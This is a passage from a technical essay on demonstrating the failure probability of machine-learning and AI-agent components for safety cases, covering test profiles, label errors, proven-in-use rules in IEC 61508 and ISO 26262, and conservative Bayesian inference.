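The agent is exactly the same in both rows, but it fails more than five times as often in use as in the tests.

A clean record can hide this. 15,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.0002, but if only 1% of them cover rare conditions, those 150 runs alone support a bound of only 0.02. If rare conditions make up 10% of use, they could contribute 0.002 to the PFD, ten times the bound from the pooled record. The solution is to test the rare conditions separately, with many more runs, and weight the results by how often those conditions occur in use.

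The weighting also matters for tests designed to break the model. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes testing that assesses reliability from testing that looks for faults. A fault-finding test set deliberately includes a higher share of hard cases than occurs in use, so its failure rate is not a PFD until somebody corrects for the difference.

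Measuring how closely the test inputs resemble real ones gives a crude check on the profile. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Kaur notes that the queries represent ordinary use rather than attacks, which the benchmarks may resemble more closely. A large gap is a warning, but a small one would not prove that the component fails equally often on test and real inputs.

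### Performance that depends on the situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation. Engineers divide the operating conditions by factors such as weather and light, count successes and failures in each combination, and weight the results by how often each combination occurs. If a car detects rain with 80% confidence, the method assigns 0.8 of the observation to rain and 0.2 to dry weather.

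The researchers first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but stayed more uncertain for rare situations. They then tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on a validation set of 10,000 driving images. Recall is the share of people in the images whom the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
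|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The method starts each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6 out of 24, or 0.25. The uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations by their frequency, they got the same recall as from the pooled data, 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The pooled calculation had not accounted for the small number of observations in some situations or the doubt about how often each situation occurs.

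If the 22 cases of fog at dawn or dusk are independent, recall in these conditions is below 0.42 at 95% confidence, far worse than on a clear day. Herd and colleagues are therefore too generous in classing this as a situation where recall looks adequate but the data are too few. The low recall is enough to justify keeping the detector out of fog, which they also mention as an option.

The starting assumptions matter only where data are scarce. Switching from a pessimistic assumption to an optimistic one raised the fog estimate from 0.217 to 0.283, but changed the clear-day estimate only in the fourth decimal place. Mislabelling even a few clear-day results as fog visibly raised the fog estimate, so an error in the weather record can make a weak detector look better.

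The method still requires independent outcomes within each situation, but several of the 22 people may appear in the same photograph, and the researchers acknowledge that failures may cluster around details such as dark clothing at night. Finer categories would help, but each added factor multiplies the number of situations and leaves fewer observations in each. The method also cannot estimate performance in a situation that nobody thought of.

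### Simulated tests

Simulation is fast, and developers can use it to test the agent in fog or during sensor maintenance as often as they want. But a simulator contains only the conditions that someone built into it. If every simulated sensor reports pressure in bar, no number of runs will show that the agent misreads sensors that report in psi.

A simulated record therefore needs evidence that the simulator matches the plant. The agent's real failure probability is at most its failure probability in simulation plus the probability that simulation and reality give different results. Suppose the developer runs the agent in shadow mode, where it receives real data but cannot act, and reproduces 300 real excursions in the simulator with the same result each time. The probability of a mismatch could still be as high as 0.01 at 95% confidence, which is 100 times the failure probability the agent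 must stay below. Collecting 300 excursions would also take 600 reactor-years at 0.5 excursions a year.

If the physics is well understood, it may justify more trust in the simulator than 300 comparisons can. The claim then depends mainly on that physics and on evidence that the simulated sensors, operators and faults cover what happens at the plant.

### Complete failure detection

If the checker misses some failures, the test record shows fewer than occurred. Suppose the checker detects 80% of failures, whatever their type. The probability of a detected failure is then 0.8*p*, so *n* runs without a detected failure support an upper bound on *p* of 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*, which is a quarter higher than the usual 3/*n*. For 30,000 runs, the bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.000125, and the developer would need 37,500 runs to bring it back to 0.0001.

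The developer can estimate the checker's detection rate by planting known failures among the runs. If the checker finds 80 of 100 planted failures, the true rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence, so it would be prudent to raise the bound by nearly 40% rather than 25%. This allowance does not cover kinds of failure that the checker never recognises. For example, a checker that confirms the agent sent a close command, but not which valve it addressed, will record every close command sent to the wrong valve as correct.

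Many developers use a language model as the checker. Because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, having it judge each run five times provides less evidence than five independent judgments would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the correction for clusters to such repeated judgments. With a correlation of 0.5, five judgments provide less evidence than two independent ones.

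Another component's failure can also mask the agent's. If the valve sticks during an excursion, engineers may blame the valve and never notice that the agent sent no command. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the count include masked failures.

For a vision model, the checker usually compares the model's output with labels people drew on the images, and these labels miss some objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators relabel images from four widely used datasets. Expert reviewers then looked for visible objects the labels had missed.

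| Dataset | Missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% |

The KITTI figure is high partly because the reviewers counted objects in areas that the dataset's makers had deliberately left out. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators clearly agreed on, the missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of the original number of labels. Pedestrians are still a concern, because *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports 1,567 pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images after careful checking, against 896 in the original labels.

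A detector probably struggles with many of the same objects that annotators overlook, so leaving those objects unlabelled is likely to make its measured miss rate too low. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them unlabelled. If the detector misses 2% of the labelled pedestrians and half of the unlabelled ones, its measured miss rate is 2%, but its true miss rate is 6.8%. Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of models. The original labels may therefore be good enough for choosing a detector, but not for supporting its failure probability in a safety case.

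### What a failure log has to record

A complete count of failures can still omit important information. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in an automated car. The monitor either allows each manoeuvre that the main driving software proposes or intervenes. An unnecessary intervention is a false positive, and allowing a dangerous manoeuvre is a false negative.

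To identify these failures, analysts have to judge whether each manoeuvre was safe or would have been. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, later sensor data can show this. If the monitor intervenes, the car never carries out the manoeuvre, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened, including how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the resulting label depends on the simulation, but they treat every label as correct in their calculations.

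The illustrative log covers a single software version in a narrow set of conditions, such as driving through city junctions on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second. It contains 50,000 classifications, of which 49,996 are correct, two are false positives and two are false negatives. If the classifications are independent, the four failures support an upper bound of about 0.00018 on the probability of failure per classification, at 95% confidence. Independence is doubtful because, at ten classifications a second, the log would cover less than an hour and a half of driving.

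Now suppose the log recorded only "four failures", without their types. An assessor might try to allow for the missing detail by using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which gives the least favourable conclusion consistent with the data and a few stated prior beliefs. To find out whether this works, Salako and Muhammad proved four theorems, covering logs with and without failure types, each under two sets of prior beliefs. One set assumes a tiny minimum for the total failure probability, and the other assumes a minimum for the probability of each type of failure.

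In Salako and Muhammad's main scenario, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor's failure probability is no higher than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and wants to be 95% confident of a chosen upper bound afterwards. As long as no failure occurs, all four theorems require the same number of classifications. Salako and Muhammad then assumed that the monitor failed once and calculated how many more failure-free classifications would restore the 95% confidence. The table gives the results for a failure after about 9 × 10¹¹ failure-free classifications.

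| Prior belief | Failure type not recorded | Failure type recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the total only | about 10¹⁰ | no number is enough |
| Minimum for each type | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹³ |

An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed therefore regains confidence at least a thousand times sooner than one who also knows the type of failure. If the failure was a false positive, a sceptic who knows this can assume that a good monitor would almost never produce one, which makes a single false positive almost conclusive evidence that the monitor is bad. A sceptic who does not know the type cannot argue this way, because the failure might have been a false negative.

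CBI guarantees a conservative answer only for the data and statistical model used. When the failure types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split between false positives and false negatives, and reporting the lowest confidence. Four failures have five possible splits, from zero false positives to four.

The result that no amount of clean operation is enough depends on believing that false positives are practically impossible, which few assessors would. The numbers are also illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from ASIL D. But recording failure types takes little effort, and the safety case needs them anyway because the two types cause different accidents. An unnecessary intervention may lead to a rear-end collision, while a missed danger may lead to the crash the monitor was meant to prevent. Two failures of each type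 in 50,000 classifications support a separate bound of about 0.00013 for each type.

Salako and Muhammad also examined an assessor who is unsure whether the classifications are independent. As clean operation accumulates, this assessor's worst-case confidence rises and then falls, eventually to zero. A very long clean run might only mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions. Tests in deliberately varied conditions can reduce that doubt, but more hours of the same kind cannot remove it.

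### A fixed version

Pan and colleagues tie reliability evidence to the exact configuration that produced it, including the prompt, the tools and the workflow. The model alone does not identify that configuration. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worse although the model's weights stayed the same. One lowered the default reasoning effort, and another added an instruction to be less verbose. The changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic reported that its internal use and evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems.

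The third change concerned the agent's memory. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the company wanted to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every turn. A pressure agent may wait months between real excursions, while its test excursions follow each other within minutes, so a bug like this could affect every real demand and none of the tests.

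Sometimes the model itself changes without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version behind an existing model name. It also mentions an identifier that OpenAI supplies to help users notice such changes. The developer should log any such identifier with every run, along with the prompt, the settings and the version of each tool. Tool versions matter because an update to the program that reads the sensor can change the units the agent sees without altering the agent's files.

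Repeating a fixed set of tests every day is useful only for detecting large changes. If an unannounced update raised the agent's failure probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, a hundred daily tests would produce a failure only about once every ten days.

An agent that keeps notes changes even if nobody updates it. For the earlier tests to remain relevant, the developer has to clear the notes, freeze them, or test the agent with the kind of notes it would have after months at the plant.

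### Hidden dependence on the environment

A log from places with good reception would not have shown the dependence that the GPS jammer exposed. An AI model on a shared server can depend on its surroundings less obviously. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several requests together, and that the grouping can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. The agent's answer may then depend on what other users are asking at the time.

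The effect is usually small. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found it negligible when a model gives its next word a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Other parts of the server can have a larger effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites research in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

Server load is a particular concern for a protective function. A power failure at the plant could upset many vessels at once, and dozens of agents might query the same server within a minute. The real demands on the pressure agent would then occur under a load it never experienced when its developer tested it on a lightly loaded server.

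The method the assessors used with the jammer works equally well for an agent. The developer can overload the server, delay network traffic, shift the clock or switch to other hardware, and repeat several thousand test excursions under each disturbance. If the results change, the developer can either remove the dependence, perhaps by running the agent on its own computer at the plant, or include the disturbance in the main tests as often as it is likely to accompany a real demand.

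## Claiming that a component is proven in use

Both standards let engineers claim that a component is "proven in use", which means that a documented operating history replaces some of the evidence about how it was developed. This is the obvious route for an AI component that has worked well for years but whose developers followed neither standard. The history must be long, and it must cover the same version of the component in the same kind of use.

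### Route 2S in IEC 61508

Route 2S is one of the three routes for existing software in Part 3 of IEC 61508, but the 2010 edition puts its conditions in clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which covers whole systems and their hardware. The new conditions of use must be the same as or close to the old ones. Where they differ, clause 7.4.10.3 requires the developer to analyse whether each difference could cause dangerous failures (an impact analysis). Analog Devices points out that the clause gives no guidance on which differences matter, and suggests temperature range, clock speed, power supply and the spread of input values. For an AI model that uses camera images, the list should also include the lens, the mounting height and the image compression.

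Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not*, which reproduces IEC guidance, adds that assessors must consider how complex and novel the design is and how serious a failure would be. A neural network is both complex and novel, so an assessor could reasonably require more evidence for it than for a relay with an equally good record. A proven-in-use claim also covers only the functions and interfaces that meet the conditions.

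The company that operates the plant remains responsible for the claim even if a supplier does the assessment. According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), the company needs at least:

- a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones;
- records of the hours in use and of every firmware revision;
- evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and configurations;
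- evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable.

A plant that rents a language model through a cloud service would struggle to keep the revision records, because the provider may change the model without notice.

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an imaginary temperature sensor to show what can go wrong with such a claim. Over a year, a hundred of these sensors have run for more than half a million hours in total without a dangerous failure, which is enough to support the SIL 1 rate at 99% confidence. A new customer's plant reaches extreme temperatures for a few hours every day, whereas the old plants reached them only when something went wrong, and then shut down. The supplier has also had to replace some discontinued chips with compatible ones, which raise error signals more often in extreme conditions.

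In the new plant, four error signals sometimes arrive at once. After this happens a few times, the memory reserved for logging them overflows and the sensor stops working. It now fails about once every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows roughly one dangerous failure in 11 years. The fault never appeared in the old plants because every shutdown restarted the software. An assessor had accepted the two uses as "sufficiently similar", which is all the 2010 text requires.

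### Stricter rules for software

IEC responded to such problems with a separate technical specification for software, IEC TS 61508-3-1, in 2016. It grew out of a German proposal. In a message reproduced by Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Ladkin explains the aim: the future use should have the same relevant statistical properties as the recorded past use, and the record should be truthful. The specification covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2. Its main conditions are:

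- The software has a requirements specification that meets IEC 61508-3, and a description of its previous use.
- The developer has documented every combination of inputs, function calls and timing that the claim covers and that will occur in the new use.
- Those combinations occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency.
- The hardware and the demand profile are identical in both uses.
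- Engineers have analysed and tested the software on the hardware it will run on, and estimated how much confidence each test provides.

Combinations outside the claim must meet separate requirements. According to the notes, hidden internal states can make software behave differently on identical inputs, and analogue inputs can make the claim difficult.

These conditions are realistic only for software with few possible inputs. A controller with eight on/off inputs has 256 input combinations, and a few years of operation may well include all those that matter, but a camera image almost never repeats. The specification suggests that partitioning the inputs mathematically can help, so a developer might group images by lighting and hand position. This works for conventional code if an engineer can show that the program treats every member of a group alike. Engineers normally can't show this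 for a neural network, which may recognise a hand in one image and miss it in another that looks almost the same.

During the drafting, Ricque (2013) objected in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that strict rules would make the route useless for plant operators and for programmable logic controllers, the standard industrial computers. Ricque thought manufacturers might, at best, use it for very small pieces of firmware. Ricque is probably right about the effect of strict rules, but Ladkin's sensor shows why looser ones are dangerous. In the same discussion, Bishop (2013) called it "pretty tricky" to show that two environments are the same, and doubted whether a developer can claim anything if they differ.

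### What the third edition changes

The third edition of IEC 61508 will incorporate the requirements of the 2016 specification into clause 7 of Part 3 and extend them to systematic capabilities SC 3 and SC 4, according to IEC's list of changes. Developers of SIL 3 and SIL 4 software could then use a route that the specification had restricted to SIL 1 and SIL 2.

The extension will help few AI components, because demonstrating the strict end of the SIL 4 band at 95% confidence for a function in continuous operation takes three billion failure-free hours, all on the same version and in matching use. Only a mass-market product could accumulate that many hours. An AI component must also fall within the edition's scope, which depends on its technology class.

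IEC has also reworded the statistical guidance in Annex D of Part 7 and added new explanations and examples. Ladkin and Littlewood called the 2010 version "sparse and sometimes misleading". Anyone who starts collecting operating data now should plan for the stricter rules, because the new edition will probably be in force before the record is long enough.

### Clause 14 of ISO 26262-8

ISO 26262 has its own version of the claim in clause 14 of Part 8, which ISO kept in the 2018 edition. *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise* (Schlummer, 2012) examines a 2010 text of the clause in detail. The manufacturer first defines the candidate, which can be a whole system, a piece of hardware or software, or a single algorithm. The definition includes the candidate's specification, interfaces, expected operating situations, and safety goals with their ASILs. If nobody has determined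 an ASIL, the manufacturer must assume ASIL D.

The next step is to analyse changes. New calibration or configuration data count as a change to the candidate if they could affect a safety goal. The analysis also covers changes around the candidate, such as a new mounting position or an update to another component that interacts with it. The manufacturer may treat a change as uncritical only after showing conclusively that it has no effect on safety.

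The manufacturer then adds up the operating hours of all vehicles with the candidate, each observed for at least a year, and counts the observable incidents. An observable incident is an event that the manufacturer can notice, that the candidate caused and that had the potential to violate a safety goal, even if it didn't lead to an accident. The last column of the table assumes that a car runs for 400 hours a year, as Schlummer does.

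| ASIL | Highest incident rate, per hour | Interim limit, per hour | Hours needed with no incidents | Cars needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 30,000 |
| B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 300,000 |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 3 million |

The figure for ASIL A matches the 12 million hours that Analog Devices calculates for the 2018 edition. All the figures assume the 70% confidence level that ISO 26262 sets. The interim limit, for a candidate that has recently gone into production and has had no incidents, cuts the hours to a third. Schlummer notes that the standard gives no reason for the factor of three.

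These rates are the closest thing in ISO 26262 to a failure-rate limit for software, but they apply only to proven-in-use arguments. Each is a tenth of the PMHF limit for the same ASIL, where one exists, and covers both systematic and random failures. If a manufacturer meets them, the standard accepts the record in place of evidence that the software satisfies the usual development requirements.

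Schlummer finds several weaknesses in the clause. It assumes a constant incident rate, although complex electronics often fail more frequently when new, and it requires extra measures for other incident patterns without specifying them. It also doesn't specify what gives an incident the "potential" to violate a safety goal. This omission is serious for a pedestrian detector, because a missed pedestrian could have led to a crash even if the driver was already braking.

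### What operating records reveal and conceal

The best argument for the proven-in-use route is that real operation exposes a component to situations that reviewers and testers never thought of. Analog Devices recommends showing an assessor that a part works in, for example, ten different products, because ten teams have then validated it with a wider range of inputs. Operators can also pool their experience. Schlummer describes a database in the German process industry that holds failure records from about 40,000 protective systems at some 40 companies. Companies can use it to get failure rates for common types of equipment.

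Ladkin's continuation of the sensor story also favours operating evidence. The supplier fixes the fault, formally verifies the software and collects another half a million hours without failure, this time in the right environment. A customer then asks for SIL 2, for which the record is too short. A competitor with far thinner records wins the order because its developers followed the prescribed methods, which is enough under IEC 61508. A system that produces this result is hard to defend, because the losing product is better documented.

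However, a clean record may mean that nobody reported the failures. Analog Devices notes that people tolerate software glitches, and that such failures often disappear before anyone can reproduce them. Carmakers have large warranty databases, but a driver whose car fails to detect a pedestrian has no broken part to return. If drivers report only one incident in ten, a record with no reported incidents provides only as much evidence as a tenth of its hours would with full reporting. The hours may also be overstated, because some of the devices counted as operating may be spares in storage.

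Other equipment can mask failures too. If a radar cancels most of a camera's false detections, a fleet with both will have few incidents, and the camera's record will look excellent. A cheaper car with the same camera model but no radar would brake for every false detection.

A change of use can be just as damaging. Loebl's notes on safety standards cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software performed as specified and still destroyed the rocket in 1996. Part of that software had flown successfully on Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly after launch. For the American nuclear regulator, Loebl also had to evaluate a company's claim that its software suited new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. An assessor of such a claim should first ask how the company would have known about a failure.

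### A frozen vision model and a changing agent

Suppose two components are candidates for a proven-in-use claim. The first is a pedestrian detector that has run unchanged for three years in 200,000 cars, and its maker wants to reuse it in a new car with the same camera. The safety goal, rated ASIL C, is to prevent unjustified braking. The second is the pressure agent, which now protects vessels at 500 plants. Its supplier changes the model, the prompts or the tools every month.

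| Condition | Frozen pedestrian detector | Agent with monthly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged version | Passes if the weights, code and calibration are the same | Fails every month |
| Long enough record | Passes for ASIL C if there were no incidents | Fails, with about 21 real excursions per version |
| Same use | Plausible in a similar car on similar roads | Plausible at the same plants, doubtful at others |
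| Complete failure records | Doubtful, because drivers may not report false braking | Possible if each plant logs every excursion and command |
| All inputs documented, with the same frequencies (IEC only) | Fails, because images hardly ever repeat | Fails, because text inputs vary and stored notes add hidden states |

At 400 hours a year, the detector's fleet has accumulated 240 million hours, twice what ASIL C requires. A single incident would raise the requirement to about 244 million, and the fleet would have to drive for another 18 days. (Some engineers, Analog Devices reports, would not accept even that. They would have the developer fix the cause of any systematic failure and start counting again.)

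It is harder to decide what counts as an incident. Suppose the detector triggers braking for a shadow once in a million kilometres. At an average of 40 kilometres per hour, that is once in 25,000 hours, or about 9,600 times in the whole record. If the maker counts these events, the incident rate is 4,000 times the ASIL C limit. If the maker leaves them out as performance shortfalls, which are outside the scope of ISO 26262, the detector can pass. But the claim then covers only malfunctions, and the maker still needs evidence under SOTIF for the braking at shadows.

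A frozen model that detects hands near a machine's blade would have to meet the IEC rules. Its surroundings hardly change, so its operating conditions are easier to match than a car's. Under the 2010 text, an assessor might accept it as proven in use for a SIL 1 function in an identical machine. It would probably fail under the 2016 specification and the third edition because nobody can document every image it will receive.

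The agent much more clearly fails to qualify as proven in use. If each vessel has 0.5 excursions a year, the 500 plants together have about 21 a month. Even if the agent handles all of them correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 0.13, which is outside the SIL 1 band. The supplier then releases the next version, so the count restarts from zero.

By the logic of the ISO analysis, the supplier can keep the operating record after even a small change only with evidence that the change cannot affect safety. This applies to a new prompt, which changes the agent's configuration, and to an updated tool, which changes its environment. Nobody can get that evidence by reading the model's weights, so the supplier would have to test the new version again, and the claim would then rest on the tests instead of the operating history. In Martyn (2013), a contribution to the discussion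 in which Ricque took part, every failure or change goes to a safety assessor, which for this agent would mean a new assessment every month. The system leaves service if its safety case no longer holds and nothing else can assure its safety.

Freezing the agent would solve only part of the problem, because the 500 plants would need 120 years to accumulate the roughly 30,000 failure-free excursions that the reactor trip's budget requires. Simulated excursions are much faster, but they are tests, not operating history. The supplier has a better chance of showing that the conventional program, which reads the sensor and sends the command to the valve, is proven in use. If that program never changes, and the supplier can show that changes to the model do not affect it, the supplier can count the program's operating history separately. Ladkin's supplier similarly separates the sensor's measuring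 software from its faulty logger.

A successful claim would cover only the component, version and use that the record describes. The detector's maker would need a new analysis to extend it to a retrained model, a different camera or a lorry. The claim also would not give the whole braking system an ASIL.

The 61508 Association, Schlummer, Ladkin and Analog Devices give no example of an AI component that has qualified as proven in use under either standard. A successful claim may still exist, because they wrote mainly about conventional equipment and companies seldom publish their safety cases. To evaluate such a claim, an assessor would need to know which version qualified, for which function, and how its operators counted failures.

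## Combining test results with prior evidence

With testing alone, it would take about 30,000 failure-free runs to support the pressure agent's share of the reactor trip's failure budget, and a carmaker may need hundreds of millions of miles. But an assessor usually knows more about a component than its test results. Engineers have reviewed the training data, compared the instructions with the hazard and seen how similar products performed. This process evidence doesn't give a failure rate, but it can make a low failure rate more believable before testing starts. Bayesian inference combines that belief with the test results.

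### Updating a belief

In the earlier example of 100 agents, 99 of them slightly worse than the bound and one almost perfect, an agent that passes the 500-run test has only an 18% chance of being the good one. If 90 of the 100 had been good, an agent that passed the same test would have a 99.5% chance of being good.

An assessor who has only one agent replaces the starting mix with a degree of belief, which statisticians call the prior. The updated belief after the test is the posterior:

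posterior odds = prior odds × (chance that a good agent passes ÷ chance that a bad agent passes)

A posterior confidence of 95% means that, after seeing the results, the assessor considers it 95% likely that this agent is below the limit. A classical confidence of 95% only describes how rarely an agent above the limit would pass the test. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two differ radically in meaning, so a safety case should state which kind it reports.

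A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure probabilities, which is far more than most assessors can justify. A common shortcut is to treat all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Herd and colleagues do this in effect when they start each driving situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This prior gives the agent a 50% chance of failing on more than half of all demands, which nobody who had reviewed its development would believe.

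### The worst prior consistent with the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires from the assessor only beliefs that the evidence can support. Suppose an assessor is prepared to defend a single statement, that with confidence θ = 90% the agent's failure probability is at most ε = 10⁻⁴. The developer wants to claim a looser bound, *b* = 10⁻³, after *n* failure-free tests.

The assessor's statement leaves open how the belief is spread within each range, so CBI chooses the spread that is worst for the claim:

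1. The share θ can lie anywhere from 0 to ε. Of these agents, one with a failure probability of exactly ε is the least likely to pass, so CBI puts the whole share there. The chance of passing is (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Any part of it between ε and *b* would support the claim, so CBI puts it all above *b*. Of the agents that violate the claim, those just above *b* pass most often, with a probability of almost (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

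The posterior confidence that the failure probability is at most *b* is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

For 1,000 failure-free tests, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.905 and (1 − *b*)ⁿ is 0.368. With θ = 0.9, the result is 0.814 ÷ (0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%.

| Prior confidence θ that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ | Confidence in 10⁻³ after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻³ |
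|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 830 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 2,330 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 5,710 |

The classical calculation takes about 3,000 tests, so a prior confidence of 0.9 saves more than two thirds of them. However, an assessor who is 90% confident in a bound of 10⁻⁴ is already at least 90% confident in 10⁻³, so the 830 tests add only the last five percentage points needed to reach 95%. At θ = 0.95, the developer could make the claim without any tests. When θ is below about 0.56, CBI requires more tests than the classical method.

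Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of testing supports a bound below ε. The agent's share of the reactor's failure budget is 10⁻⁴, so if the assessor starts with 90% confidence in that same bound, the confidence stays at 90% however many tests the agent passes. The assessor would need prior confidence in a stricter bound. With 90% confidence in 10⁻⁵, for example, 8,300 clean runs would be enough instead of 30,000, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that confidence in an agent.

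The worst-case prior changes with the question and isn't what the assessor believes. A plant owner may mainly want to know whether the agent will handle every excursion in the reactor's remaining life, perhaps ten in 20 years. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for questions like this. After 1,000 clean runs and with θ = 0.9, the chance that the agent handles all ten is at least 99.86%. The worst-case prior for this question places the unfavourable tenth of the belief at a failure probability of about 0.00113, compared with just above 0.001 for the earlier question. An assessor who reused the earlier prior would get a slightly optimistic answer, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such reuse can only err in that direction.

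### Road testing with a prior

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to Kalra and Paddock's comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. At Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, 69 million miles would take about four months and 476 million would take well over two years.

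The prior is a much stronger claim than the conclusion it helps to support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could be based on simple safety channels without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, are more doubtful about this approach for cars on public roads, because dangerous situations there can be hard to detect and resolve. Their doubt is persuasive, and it makes 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement hard to defend before a car has driven in traffic.

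A single death also removes the advantage. After one death, CBI with the same 90% prior requires 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, compared with 1.15 billion for the prior that treats all values as equally likely. As with the driving monitor's single false positive, a sceptic can treat the death as strong evidence that the car misses its target.

### The possibility that software has no faults

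Conventional software can be free of dangerous faults, in which case its probability of systematic failure is zero. A program that compares a pressure with a limit and closes a valve may be short enough for engineers to prove it correct. They might still have misunderstood the hazard or made a mistake in the proof, so an assessor might be 90% confident, rather than certain, that the program has no dangerous faults.

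Being 90% confident that a program has no faults is much more useful than being 90% confident that its failure probability is small. A program with no faults never fails, so the chance of running indefinitely without failure is at least 90%. If the assessor is instead 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, the worst-case chance of completing 100,000 demands without failure is close to zero. There is also no longer a lower limit on the failure probability that testing can support, because ε is now 0. About 7,500 failure-free demands support a bound of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, and 75,000 support 10⁻⁵.

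Bishop and colleagues consider such a belief plausible for very simple systems but not generally for the control functions of automated vehicles, which are complex and depend heavily on machine learning. In their study of the driving monitor, Salako and Muhammad assume that a classifier is imperfect. They cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors.

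The pressure agent's developer can't rule out a fault, even though the agent has made no dangerous error in 5,000 runs. A language model normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution, which leaves some chance, however small, of a wrong command. The developer can switch off the random choice, but nobody can tell from the weights whether there is a demand on which the agent always fails. Even conventional software can have faults after careful development. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

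### What could justify the prior confidence

Ideally, a prior confidence of 90% would mean that nine out of ten comparable systems, developed and checked in the same way, had met the target after long use. Zhao and colleagues propose deriving θ from such a history and reducing it for doubts about the data. No such history exists for agents, and gathering one would require extensive testing. Showing that one earlier agent met a target of 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 demands without a failure, and showing a success rate of nine in ten would require testing at least ten agents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* that the prior knowledge Bayesian models require is hard to gather for machine learning.

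Without a track record, assessors must rely on expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for turning that judgement into probabilities, such as asking experts how surprised they would be by particular failures. The experts would consider independent test results, the rigour of development and experience with similar systems. These methods make a judgement easier to check but do not produce a uniquely correct θ, so Salako and Muhammad also recommend repeating the calculation for other defensible values. If experts put θ between 0.7 and 0.9 for the pressure agent, the developer should plan for 2,330 clean runs instead of 830.

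The same evidence must not count twice. If the agent's first 500 clean runs persuaded the experts to choose 0.9, those runs cannot also count toward the 830. The experts should also be independent of the developer, who needs 1,500 fewer runs if the experts choose 0.9 instead of 0.7.

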